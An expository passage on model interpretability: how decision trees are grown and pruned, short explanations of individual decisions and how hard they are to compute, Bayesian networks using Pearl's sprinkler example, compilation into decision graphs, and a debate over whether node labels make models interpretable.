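Missing a patient who is about to die is a worse mistake than labelling a survivor high-risk, and Breiman and his colleagues weighted the two mistakes 8 to 3. If a share p of the patients in a leaf die, labelling them all low-risk gives an average penalty of 8p per patient, and labelling them all high-risk gives 3(1 − p). "High risk" has the lower penalty whenever p is above 3/11, or about 27%. Most of the patients in a high-risk leaf may therefore survive, and nobody could tell this from the tree's three questions alone.

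### Growing the tree

The training algorithm starts with all the patients in one group and looks for the question that best separates those who died from those who survived. Every candidate question has the form "is this input at or below this value?", and the algorithm only needs to test values that occur in the data. With 215 patients and 19 variables, there are at most 4,085 candidates for the first question, so a computer can try them all.

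To compare them, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is the Gini impurity:

$$\text{impurity} = 1 - p_{\text{died}}^2 - p_{\text{survived}}^2$$

A group's Gini impurity is 0 if everyone in it had the same outcome and 0.5 if it is evenly divided. If 20 of 100 patients died, the impurity is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. Suppose a question about blood pressure separates 20 patients, of whom 12 died, from 80 patients, of whom 8 died. The impurities of the two groups are 0.48 and 0.18, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.24, so the question has reduced the impurity by 0.08. A question that put 10 deaths in each of two groups of 50 would not have reduced it. The algorithm keeps the question with the largest reduction and then repeats the search within each new group.

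Counting errors instead would miss useful questions. Suppose that 40 of 80 patients died. One question splits them into a group in which 30 of 40 died and a group in which 10 of 40 died. Another splits them into a group in which 40 of 60 died and a group in which all 20 survived. If each group gets the label of its majority, both questions lead to 20 errors. The second question is still better, because the group of 20 survivors needs no further questions, and the Gini measure reflects this (0.33 against 0.375, where lower is better).

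The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping as soon as the next question brings little improvement can fail, as the two drugs that cancel each other out show. Suppose that equal numbers of patients take neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both, and that only the patients on a single drug recover. Asking about the first drug splits the patients into two groups, and half of each group recovers, so the question seems useless. Asking each group about the second drug then sorts every patient correctly. The whole tree needs only three questions, but the algorithm would miss it if it stopped because the first question brought no improvement.

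### Pruning it back

Breiman and his colleagues therefore let the tree grow until every leaf contains only one outcome. This tree makes no errors on its training data, but many of its questions fit accidents of those particular patients and would mislead a doctor about new ones. The next step is to cut branches off. For this they used a score that charges for every leaf:

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha \times (\text{number of leaves})$$

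R(T) is the penalty for the tree's mistakes, and α is the penalty for each leaf, much like the penalty for each input in a scoring system. Suppose that replacing a branch of five leaves with a single leaf would raise the error rate by two percentage points. The four extra leaves then lower the error rate by an average of half a point each, so the branch is removed once α reaches 0.005. As α rises from zero, the tree gets smaller and smaller until only one leaf remains.

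To choose among them, the developer divides the records into about ten parts, grows and prunes trees on all but one, and tests them on the one left out. After repeating this with each part left out in turn, the developer takes the value of α with the lowest cost and uses it to prune the tree grown on all the records. The American Mathematical Society's column applies this method to 150 irises of three species. A fully grown tree classifies every flower correctly. A tree with only two questions, about the length and width of the petals, misclassifies 4% of them but would probably do better on new flowers.

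The method picks one question at a time and never reconsiders an earlier one, so the finished tree may not be the best tree of its size. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, classify this way of growing a tree as a heuristic, and survey newer methods that can search for an optimal tree but need much more computation. A doctor can use the finished tree without understanding how it was built.

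Räz points out that small changes in the training data can produce a different tree. If two variables separate the patients almost equally well, a few cases may determine which one the tree uses. The 16 variables missing from the heart-attack tree may therefore still be related to survival.

### A plain description for every leaf

Every patient in a leaf has given the same answers, so the answers on the way to a leaf describe exactly who is in it. The heart-attack tree has four leaves:

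| Lowest pressure | Age | Sinus tachycardia | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 or less | any | either | high |
| above 91 | 62.5 or less | either | low |
| above 91 | over 62.5 | yes | high |
| above 91 | over 62.5 | no | low |

In mathematical terms, the tree cuts the space of possible inputs into regions R₁ to Rₘ and gives each region a constant prediction c:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i \, I(x \in R_i)$$

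The function I is 1 if the input x lies in the region and 0 if it doesn't. Since x lies in exactly one region, the sum has only one non-zero term, which is that region's prediction.

The regions have simple descriptions because each cut the algorithm makes divides one existing region in two at a single value of a single input. A new region therefore has its parent's description plus one condition. Räz, following a standard textbook, notes that an arbitrary division of the input space into rectangles could be complicated to describe. Even a long path through the tree often has a short description, because conditions on the same input merge. "Over 40", "not over 70" and "over 55" combine into "between 55 and 70".

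Physicians seem to like decision trees because they resemble clinical reasoning. Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, warns that tree methods have several limitations despite this apparent resemblance. A leaf need not correspond to a medical category. The high-risk patients in the heart-attack tree fall into two leaves, one for people whose blood pressure dropped and one for older people with a fast heartbeat, and the two groups may have little in common except a high risk of death.

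### Twenty questions and a million leaves

The heart-attack tree is small, and each prediction from it takes only a few questions. A full tree of depth 20 has 20 questions on every path, so someone with a patient's record and the diagram could still reach a prediction in perhaps a couple of minutes. But the tree has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, leaves, and reading them all at one per second would take about twelve days without stopping.

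But depth alone doesn't determine a tree's size. Every question in the heart-attack tree has at least one answer that leads straight to a leaf, and a tree of that shape with 20 questions would have only 21 leaves. A doctor could read it from top to bottom like a checklist. The amount of training data also limits the number of leaves, because each leaf holds at least one training case. A tree trained on 215 patients can't have more than 215 leaves, while a full tree of depth 20 needs over a million cases. Hospitals rarely have that many heart-attack patients, but a large bank may well have that many borrowers.

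Räz concludes that decision trees are interpretable only if they are small. A tree that grows without limit can reproduce any finite set of training data, so a reader learns very little from knowing that a model is a tree. Linear models have this problem less, because a straight line can't bend to meet every point. Since Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree, the argument works without an exact limit on the number of leaves.

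A large number of inputs is less of a problem. A tree with three questions is just as easy to read whether the developer started with 19 variables or 19,000, because variables that don't appear in the tree don't affect its predictions. The same is true of a linear model in which most weights are zero.

### Questions about pixels

A short path helps only if the reader knows what the questions mean. In one informal test, a programmer trained two decision trees on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The first tree used five named properties: the average brightness of the image, the brightness of its outline, the number of corners in the outline, and the width and height of the digit. The second used the brightness of each of the 784 pixels.

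At depth three, the tree with named properties classified 33% of the training images correctly, and the pixel tree classified 50%. Guessing would give about 10%. Neither tree could have done very well, because a tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, so it can predict at most eight of the ten classes.

The questions in the first tree make sense. One is whether the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide. If it is, the tree predicts a 1, which is usually the thinnest digit. Another uses the number of corners to tell a 4 from a 7. The second tree has questions such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than a certain value, and it is not at all clear why the algorithm chose those pixels. Anyone can follow the steps, since each one just compares two numbers, but they don't explain why the image should be called a 4.

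The programmer could raise the first tree's accuracy to about 50% by letting it grow to a depth of ten, but a tree that deep can have as many as 1,023 questions, compared with seven in the pixel tree. So to reach 50% accuracy in this test, the programmer had to give up either readable questions or a compact tree. The test doesn't prove that this choice is unavoidable, because the five properties are crude. A small tree could probably do better with more carefully chosen properties, such as closed loops or the direction of strokes. But someone would have to work those out by hand, which is much harder for photographs of faces or street scenes.

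### Two ways of understanding a model

Räz looked for a property that makes both linear models and decision trees easy to understand, and came to the view that people understand each in a different way.

People can understand a linear model from the form of its function. The model behaves the same way everywhere, so changing one patient's age from 40 to 41 shows how an extra year changes the output for every other patient. Räz describes this as working from the bottom up.

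Making small changes to a patient's data reveals almost nothing about a tree. The prediction for the 70-year-old patient would be the same at 64, 71 or 95. Age matters only when it crosses 62.5, and only for patients with tachycardia whose blood pressure stayed above 91. A reader couldn't infer this from the leaf for low blood pressure. The reader has to start at the top, see how the questions divide up the patients, and then look at the prediction for each group. A tree is therefore understandable only if its partition of the inputs is simple.

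None of the obvious mathematical properties is common to all linear functions and decision trees. A linear function is continuous, meaning that its output never jumps, and it has a slope everywhere, whereas a tree's output jumps, and so has no slope, at every threshold that affects the prediction. A linear function is also monotone, meaning that raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction or never changes it. A tree need not be, since even a small one could label patients high-risk if their temperature is below 35 °C or above 40 °C and low-risk in between. The only functions in both families are constants, which come from a tree with no questions or a linear model in which every weight is zero, and which are perfectly interpretable but predict the same thing for everyone.

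Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, come close to combining the two approaches in a single model. They add up terms that are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other. One term might be the number of years by which a patient's age exceeds 60. Multiplying it by the number of points by which the blood pressure falls short of 100 gives a term that affects only older patients with low pressure. The thresholds resemble the questions in a tree, and the sum resembles a linear model. But when the algorithm removes terms to keep the model simple, it has to penalize both the number of terms and the number of thresholds, and Räz finds no theoretical reason for any particular balance between the two penalties. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of simplicity.

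Räz's argument rules out a shared property of the functions, but some other test might still pick out interpretable models of every family. Such a test might measure how much a person needs to know to be sure of the model's output in a given case. Computer scientists have studied a precise version of this idea.

### Tests that make no difference

The path to a leaf can include facts that had no bearing on the prediction, which makes it an imperfect explanation. The 70-year-old patient's path to the high-risk leaf lists a blood pressure above 91, an age above 62.5 and sinus tachycardia. A doctor might take this to mean that the blood pressure counted against the patient. But if it had been 91 or less, the tree would have classified the patient as high-risk after the first question. The patient's age and tachycardia are therefore enough for a high-risk prediction at any blood pressure.

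The other three-question path has a similar flaw. A patient over 62.5 with a pressure above 91 and no tachycardia is low-risk, but a younger patient with the same pressure would also be low-risk, so age is irrelevant here. Half of the leaves in one of the simplest trees in the literature therefore include an unnecessary condition.

The tree classifies a patient as high-risk if their blood pressure drops to 91 or less, or if they are over 62.5 years old and have tachycardia, and as low-risk otherwise. For any patient, one or two of these three facts are enough to guarantee the prediction. But any tree that asks about them one at a time, in whatever order, has a path with three questions.

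*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives a similar example with a tree for an unnamed disease. Rob has diabetes, is underweight and has blood type A, and the tree predicts that he has the disease. His path through the tree includes a question about his weight, but his diabetes and blood type are sufficient for the prediction, whatever his weight. The tree predicts the disease for all overweight people with diabetes, and for underweight or normal-weight people with diabetes if their blood type is A.

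Darwiche also shows that there can be more than one correct explanation. Rob also gets this prediction because he has diabetes, his weight isn't normal and his blood type isn't O. His weight matters here because this explanation is less specific about his blood type. In another of Darwiche's trees, a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28 gets a "yes". The reason on the path is being at least 40 with an index of at least 25. Being at least 18 with an index of at least 27 would also have been enough, but that reason isn't on the path. A person contesting the decision would need to know both reasons, because if they disproved one, the other would still be enough for a "yes".

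### Short explanations for every decision

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) defines interpretability by the length of such explanations. An explanation here is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's decision, where removing any input would lose that guarantee. A family of models is interpretable if, for some fixed number k, every decision by every model in the family has an explanation with at most k inputs.

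Trees with a limited depth pass, because the inputs on a path always guarantee the decision at the end of it. Cooper and colleagues say that no other commonly used family passes. Linear classifiers, which predict "yes" when a weighted sum is high enough, fail, as do random forests and neural networks. For example, a linear classifier might have 101 yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and predict "yes" if at least 51 of them are yes. This rule is simple, but guaranteeing a decision requires at least 51 inputs, because with only 50 fixed, the rest could still change the result. A tree that followed the same rule would need a path with all 101 questions.

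This definition therefore captures only one of Räz's two kinds of understanding, the one that suits trees, and excludes a model that most people would find transparent. A small scoring system still meets the definition, but only trivially, because a model with five inputs can't need more than five of them to explain anything. The definition also doesn't require the inputs to have a meaning, so the pixel tree for digits meets it as easily as the heart-attack tree.

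Cooper and colleagues also studied a second kind of explanation, which gives the smallest changes that would reverse a decision. These explanations can be short even when the first kind is long. For example, if a model predicts "yes" when an even number of its inputs are yes, changing any one input reverses the decision, but guaranteeing the decision requires fixing every input. A rejected borrower who learns that one change would have led to approval may therefore still know very little about the model. However, if every decision can be guaranteed by fixing at most k inputs, then every decision can be reversed by changing at most k inputs, unless the model always gives the same answer.

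One of their results relates the length of each explanation to the size of the whole model. If no decision needs more than k inputs, then 2kᵏ explanations are enough for all possible decisions, no matter how many inputs the model has. For k = 3 this is 54, so anyone who can follow each explanation can also read them all and survey the whole model. For k = 20 the limit is about 2 × 10²⁶, which is too large to guarantee that a person could do the same.

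Models other than trees can also have short explanations. The sentence that sums up the heart-attack tree is a list of rules, any of which makes the patient high-risk. Logicians call this disjunctive normal form, or DNF. Cooper and colleagues define nested k-DNFs, a family of such lists in which every decision can be explained with at most k inputs. Three rules with three separate conditions each would belong to the family for k = 3. A tree that made the same decisions could need a path with nine questions, because a case may fail each rule only at its last condition. In experiments on various datasets, nested k-DNFs were competitive with decision trees. A short list of rules may therefore be better than a tree for yes-or-no decisions if people mostly want reasons for individual decisions.

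### Finding the explanation

A short explanation may exist without being easy to find. How hard it is depends on the type of model and on the question. For models with yes-or-no inputs, the main cases are:

| Question | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse it? | easy | easy | hard |
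| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | hard | easy | hard |
| How many of all possible inputs lead to "yes"? | easy | hard | hard |

A question is "easy" if a computer can always answer it in a number of steps that grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" if every known method can take a number of steps that grows extremely fast in the worst cases.

To check whether certain inputs guarantee a tree's decision, a computer follows the tree's branches, taking both whenever a question concerns some other input. If all the leaves it reaches give the same decision, that decision is guaranteed. For a linear classifier, it sets the other inputs to their least favourable values and computes the total once. Neural networks allow no such shortcut in general. Their neurons can act as the "and", "or" and "not" of any logical formula, so a fast way to check networks would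 also be a fast way to solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a hard problem in computer science.

Finding changes that would reverse a decision is just as easy for the two simpler models. In a tree, a computer checks each leaf with the opposite prediction and counts how many of the person's answers would have to change to reach it. In a linear classifier, it changes the inputs with the largest effect first.

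Trees and linear classifiers differ on the last two questions. Finding the smallest guarantee is easy for a linear classifier, because the computer can rank the inputs by how far each could move the total and set aside the least important ones for as long as the decision stays safe. This is harder for a tree, because the chosen inputs have to block every path to an opposite leaf, and one input may block many paths, so the best choice depends on all the others. Counting is easier for a tree. With n inputs, a leaf that lies d questions down (each about a different input) accounts for 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ of the possible cases, and the computer only has to add these numbers up. For a linear classifier, it has to count how many combinations of weights exceed a threshold, and every known exact method can take an explosive amount of work.

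Neither transparent model is therefore easier to explain than the other in every respect, but all the explanation tasks compared are hard for the neural network. Vidal and Ferry caution that "hard" here describes the worst cases. They cite tests in which leading programs for one broad class of optimization problems became between a thousand and a million times faster over roughly two decades, thanks to better methods and hardware. Many problems that were once impractical to solve now take seconds or minutes.

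To explain a tree's decision, it is often enough to find a set of inputs that guarantees the decision and from which none can be dropped, even if a smaller set exists. A computer can start with all the inputs on the path, try leaving out each one in turn, and drop it if the rest still guarantee the decision. For the 70-year-old patient, it drops the blood pressure and keeps the age and the tachycardia. A doctor could do the same with the heart-attack tree in a few seconds. In a tree with a million leaves, each check might involve a large part of the tree, which would be impossible for the doctor but still easy for a computer.

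## Bayesian networks and the sprinkler example

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. According to *Greybox XAI* (2022), Bayesian models are always at least algorithmically transparent. This claim is harder to defend for Bayesian networks than for decision trees, because the diagram doesn't show how to calculate an answer.

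The usual example comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop these networks. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011), an encyclopedia article written in 1997, describes five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. Arrows run from the season to rain and to the sprinkler, from both of these to the wet pavement, and from the wet pavement to slipperiness. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it, so the parents of "wet" are "rain" and "sprinkler". Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point.

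A missing arrow is also informative. The diagram has no arrow from the season to slipperiness because, in this model, the season makes the pavement slippery only by making it wet. In a longer article also titled *Bayesian Networks*, Pearl and Russell (2010) add that the diagram would need a direct arrow if the pavement could freeze.

### Eleven numbers in place of thirty-one

Suppose that each variable has two values, with the season either dry or rainy. There are then 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations. A full description gives a probability for each, and since these add up to 1, it takes 31 numbers. The network needs only 11. These are invented:

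| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Season is dry | none | 0.5 |
| Rain | dry season | 0.1 |
| Rain | rainy season | 0.4 |
| Sprinkler on | dry season | 0.5 |
| Sprinkler on | rainy season | 0.1 |
| Pavement wet | no rain, sprinkler off | 0 |
| Pavement wet | sprinkler only | 0.9 |
| Pavement wet | rain only | 0.9 |
| Pavement wet | rain and sprinkler | 0.99 |
| Slippery | pavement wet | 0.8 |
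| Slippery | pavement dry | 0.05 |

Each variable's rows form its conditional probability table. To recover the probability of any combination, a person multiplies one entry from each table. With S for the season, R for rain, K for the sprinkler, W for wet and L for slippery, this factorisation is:

$$P(S,R,K,W,L) = P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(K \mid S)\,P(W \mid R,K)\,P(L \mid W)$$

The probability of a dry season with no rain, the sprinkler on, and a wet and slippery pavement is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.162.

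This relies on the assumption that, once the values of a variable's parents are known, only variables downstream of it can give more information about it. For example, someone who knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about how slippery it is from hearing that rain was the cause.

The saving grows quickly with size. Forty yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need at most 160 numbers, while the full description needs more than a trillion. But a variable with ten parents needs a table with 1,024 rows. One remedy, the noisy-OR, needs only ten numbers because it gives each cause its own independent chance of failing to produce the effect. In the invented table, rain and the sprinkler each fail to wet the pavement 10% of the time, so both fail 1% of the time, which gives the 0.99 chance of wet pavement when both are present.

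### Explaining away

Suppose that someone sees a wet pavement and wonders whether the sprinkler was on. Before they looked, the probability was 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30%. To update it, they list every way the pavement could have become wet:

| Season | Sprinkler | Rain | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | on | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.02475 |
| dry | on | no | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.2025 |
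| dry | off | yes | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.0225 |
| rainy | on | yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.99 | 0.0198 |
| rainy | on | no | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.027 |
| rainy | off | yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.162 |

The rows add up to 0.459, and the rows with the sprinkler on add up to 0.274. The probability that the sprinkler was on is therefore 0.274 ÷ 0.459, or about 60%.

Then a neighbour mentions that it rained. Only the four rows with rain remain. They total 0.229, and the rows where the sprinkler was also on make up 0.045 of that, so the probability that the sprinkler was on falls to 19%. Pearl and Russell call this "explaining away", because the rain accounts for the wet pavement and leaves less reason to suspect the sprinkler.

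The fall from 60% to 19% combines two effects. Rain accounts for the wet pavement, and it also makes it more likely that the season is rainy, when people seldom use sprinklers. To separate the two, suppose the observer already knows that the season is dry. The probability that the sprinkler was on is then 50% at first, 91% after seeing the wet pavement, and 52% after hearing about the rain. If the observer had never looked at the pavement, hearing about the rain would have left the probability at 50%.

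Rain and the sprinkler therefore become related when someone observes their common effect, even though no arrow connects them. Pearl and Russell remark that explaining away is hard to represent naturally in a system of rules. A rule such as "if the pavement is wet, suspect the sprinkler" has to be partly withdrawn once it is known to have rained.

### Readable as a description, opaque as a procedure

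The sprinkler network is small and easily meets the test of decomposability. Each of its 11 numbers can be explained in one sentence, such as "in the dry season, it rains on one day in ten". The numbers are probabilities, which are easier to understand than the log-odds of logistic regression. A gardener could correct the sprinkler's table without knowing anything about the rest of the network.

Bayesian networks have trouble with the third criterion. Pearl and Russell describe them as "direct representations of the world, not of reasoning processes". The diagram of a decision tree is also a set of instructions, because the user starts at the top and follows the answers. The arrows in Pearl's network show what affects what, and a calculation may run along or against them. Predicting a wet pavement from the sprinkler goes along the arrows, and inferring the sprinkler from a wet pavement goes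 against them. The same network can be used for both, but each needs its own calculation, which the diagram doesn't spell out.

Every calculation has the same general form. For the probability that the sprinkler is on when the pavement is slippery, it is:

$$P(K{=}\text{on} \mid L{=}\text{yes}) = \frac{\sum_{S,R,W} P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(K{=}\text{on} \mid S)\,P(W \mid R,K{=}\text{on})\,P(L{=}\text{yes} \mid W)}{\sum_{S,R,K,W} P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(K \mid S)\,P(W \mid R,K)\,P(L{=}\text{yes} \mid W)}$$

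The sums run over all combinations of values of the unobserved variables. The numerator has eight terms and the denominator sixteen, and with the invented tables the answer is 56%. Each additional unobserved yes-or-no variable doubles the number of terms, so forty unobserved variables would produce about a trillion.

Computers can usually avoid writing out every term. If the arrows form a tree, each variable can pass a short summary to its neighbours, and the calculation is quick. For other networks, a common method groups variables into overlapping clusters and passes summaries between the clusters. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, so the calculation may be easy in a large but sparse network and can be infeasible in a densely connected one.

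No known method is fast for every network. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990) that exact inference is NP-hard. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) explains that this result applies when the network can have any structure and any of its variables may be observed, and that certain classes of network are easier.

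Computing probabilities in a Bayesian network can be hard because the network can represent any logical formula. Each basic variable in the formula becomes a coin toss, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a further variable whose table contains only zeros and ones. The probability that the last variable is true is above zero only if some set of values makes the formula true. A fast method for computing such probabilities would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, whose difficulty also makes neural networks hard to check.

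Pearl points out that a user can estimate in advance how much computation an exact calculation will take and switch to an approximation if it is too much. One such approximation simulates many days at random and counts how often the sprinkler was on among the days that match the evidence. Anyone can understand this method in outline, but a person can't retrace thousands of random days to see why the answer came out at 60%.

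People have trouble following the reasoning in Bayesian networks that computers can still handle. According to Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, it is "often hard to understand, even for experts" how the evidence led to a result. Their program finds the paths through a network along which the evidence has the strongest effect and describes them in words. In one example, a patient has an abnormal chest X-ray but no tuberculosis. The program explains that the X-ray makes it much more likely that the patient has either tuberculosis or cancer, and that, with tuberculosis ruled out, lung cancer becomes much more likely.

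In a test with medical examples, users found these explanations significantly more useful than those from an existing method. But Sevilla and colleagues call the formula that measures each step's effect "purely heuristic". Their explanations are post-hoc approximations of how a supposedly transparent model reached its answer.

A developer can also rewrite a Bayesian network as a diagram of the sums and products, which makes many calculations fast. Butz and colleagues (2019) note in *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* that such models are typically harder to interpret than Bayesian networks. The new diagram shows clearly how the output is calculated, but it shows less clearly which variables depend on which.

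### Turning a classifier into a decision graph

A developer often needs to answer only one question, such as whether to admit a student. A Bayesian network classifier has a fixed set of inputs, one output variable, and a probability threshold above which the decision is "yes". It therefore computes an ordinary function from inputs to decisions, which someone can try to write in a more convenient form.

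Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the example of a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions. In a naive Bayes classifier, arrows run from the output variable to every input, and there are no others. Thirty percent of applicants belong in the "admit" class, and the four inputs are distributed as follows:

| Input | Share of the "admit" class | Share of the "reject" class |
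|---|---|---|
| Has work experience | 96% | 10% |
| First-time applicant | 70% | 20% |
| Passed the entrance exam | 40% | 15% |
| Has good grades | 97% | 11% |

Take an applicant with work experience and good grades who has applied before and failed the exam. The odds start at 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43, and each input multiplies them by the ratio of its two shares:

$$0.43 \times \frac{0.96}{0.10} \times \frac{0.30}{0.80} \times \frac{0.60}{0.85} \times \frac{0.97}{0.11} \approx 9.6$$

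These odds correspond to a probability of 91%, well above the threshold of 50%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a naive Bayes classifier with yes-or-no inputs has the same form as logistic regression. Chubarian, Joyce and Turán (2025) give the same equivalence in *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width*, but say that inference is usually not explainable to users even for naive Bayes. That seems too harsh for a classifier with four inputs, since anyone who can follow the invented pneumonia model can follow this one.

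Shih and colleagues list the classifier's decision for all 16 possible applicants. It admits six of them, and the rule fits in one sentence: admit anyone with both work experience and good grades, and any first-time applicant who passed the exam and has work experience or good grades. A decision tree for this rule would contain seven questions if it asked about work experience first, then grades, then the other two. A decision graph is like a tree except that its branches can rejoin. It needs only five questions, because applicants with only work experience and applicants with only good grades face the same remaining questions and can share a path.

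*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) introduced this kind of conversion for naive Bayes. Its algorithm adds one input at a time and merges two points whenever the same further answers would lead to the same decision from both. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) gives a method for Bayesian networks in general, with guarantees on the compilation time and the size of the graph.

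In *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Zhang and Darwiche (2026) describe a faster algorithm that produces logical formulas and handles more than two classes. They tested it on 554 problems from five networks of 54 to 223 variables, with at most 30 inputs per problem and a limit of four hours. It finished 492, while the 2019 method finished 166. On four hard problems that had taken the earlier method three to eight hours, the new one took between 12 seconds and 32 minutes.

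One of their examples is a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate, whom a small network assigns to disease type 2. The formula yields two reasons, either of which guarantees the diagnosis:

- The patient has high blood pressure and a positive scan.
- The patient's blood pressure is abnormal, whether high or low, and the heart rate isn't low.

It also shows that a normal blood pressure would have changed the diagnosis. A doctor can check all of this against the formula without adding up any probabilities.

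The main limit is size. For the four hard problems, the formulas had between 5 and 2,894 parts. The largest has far fewer parts than the 4,194,304 possible combinations of 22 yes-or-no inputs, but nobody could understand it as a whole. Zhang and Darwiche show that their algorithm's running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. For naive Bayes with n yes-or-no inputs, the upper bound on the size of the decision graph is proportional to 2ⁿᐟ², which is about a thousand for 20 inputs and a billion for 60.

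Better algorithms can't remove this limit altogether. Chubarian and colleagues cite a proof that some weighted sums with a threshold require exponentially large decision diagrams of the kind used for naive Bayes. They therefore use approximate diagrams, which are surrogates with imperfect fidelity but stay reasonably small if the network isn't too tangled. They measure the error on inputs drawn from the network's own probabilities, so a diagram with low error might still get rare kinds of case wrong.

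An exact conversion reproduces every decision the classifier makes but loses other information. The admissions graph gives the same "yes" to an applicant with a probability of 56% and to one with a probability of 99.7%, and changing the threshold may require a new graph. The conversion also removes any variables between the inputs and the output, so the graph can show which facts settle a decision but not the chain of influences that made those facts relevant.

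### Arrows as causes and arrows as correlations

Pearl's arrows run from causes to effects, which is partly why the diagram is so easy to read. But the mathematics doesn't require this. In Pearl and Russell's example, an arrow from fire to smoke can represent any pattern of probabilities between the two, and so can an arrow from smoke to fire.

Suppose that a building has a fire on 1% of days, that 90% of fires produce smoke, and that there is smoke on 1% of days without a fire. These three numbers define a network with an arrow from fire to smoke. A network with the opposite arrow uses the chance of smoke (1.9%), the chance of a fire if there is smoke (48%) and the chance of a fire if there isn't (0.1%). Both networks give the same probability for every combination of fire and smoke, but their predictions differ if somebody fills the building with smoke from a machine. The first network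 correctly leaves the chance of a fire at 1%, while reading the second network's arrow as causal would raise it to 48%.

In a causal network, a person can work out the effect of an action by removing the arrows into the variable they change. Seeing that the sprinkler is on is evidence that the season is probably dry (83%), and it lowers the chance of rain from 25% to 15%. A person who turns the sprinkler on themselves learns nothing about the season or the rain, so they remove the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, and the chance of rain stays at 25%.

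A network with arrows pointing the wrong way is often also more complicated. If a developer starts with slipperiness and then adds wetness, rain, the sprinkler and the season in that order, the network needs six arrows instead of five and 13 numbers instead of 11. One of the new arrows runs from rain to the sprinkler, and a reader could easily think it means that rain switches the sprinkler on. Every number still has an exact meaning, but some of the meanings are awkward, such as the chance that the season is dry given that it rained and the sprinkler was on.

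Data can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. Pearl and Russell imagine two fair coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. The bell is related to each coin, but the coins aren't related to each other. A network in which the bell causes the coin results could produce this pattern only with finely balanced probabilities, and the slightest change in them would destroy it. Two variables alone, such as fire and smoke, provide no such clue, so whoever draws the arrow has to rely on what they already know about fires.

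A network trained on hospital records can therefore describe the patients accurately and still mislead doctors. In the pneumonia data, an arrow from asthma to survival would describe a real correlation. If the records included intensive care, a causal network could place it between asthma and survival, and doctors could then ask what would happen to asthmatic patients who didn't receive it.

### Whether the labels do the explaining

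The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks Pearl's network looks interpretable mostly because its nodes have English names. In the forum post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he proposes replacing the names with random strings. If "rain" becomes "xq7" and "sprinkler" becomes "m3b", the arrows, tables and answers stay the same, and learning about xq7 still lowers the probability of m3b from 60% to 19%. The same network could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

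For Wentworth, interpretability is about connecting the quantities inside a model to things in the world, and the mathematics of a Bayesian network does not make that connection. Checking that a node labelled "tree" represents trees is therefore as hard as checking that a neuron does. The label may even make matters worse, because readers think they already know what the node means. *Truly Part of You* recounts a similar point made in 1976 by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised programmers to replace the names in their programs with meaningless symbols and see whether they still admired the result.

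Giving the variables random names destroys the network's decomposability but not its other two properties, as it would in the blood-pressure formula. A reader can still see that two of the variables share a cause and an effect, but can't tell which event the table gives a probability of 0.9. The argument therefore mainly shows how much decomposability depends on the variables' names, which come from outside the model.

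Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, accepted the main point but called the post's title too strong. If a problem takes five unlabelled parameters with a probabilistic model and 5,000 with deep learning, then deep learning is obviously less interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is interpretable in practice, and the difference hardly matters. Byrnes suggested the more modest claim that logical and probabilistic systems can be "giant inscrutable messes too".

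It is unclear how often the probabilistic model is that much smaller. One commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many parameters as deep networks, except when people already understand the process well enough to restrict the model, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures all there is to learn. The second exception resembles Rudin's argument about noisy outcomes.

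Other commenters defended the labels. People who build a Bayesian network by hand usually choose concepts they already have and fill in the tables to match, so the names record the designers' intentions. A deep network's training algorithm adjusts all the parameters together to improve the output, and nobody decides in advance what each neuron should represent. On this view, the important difference is between models that people design and models that an algorithm learns. Olah's two-neuron network supports this view because every part of it has an obvious purpose, even though it is a neural network.

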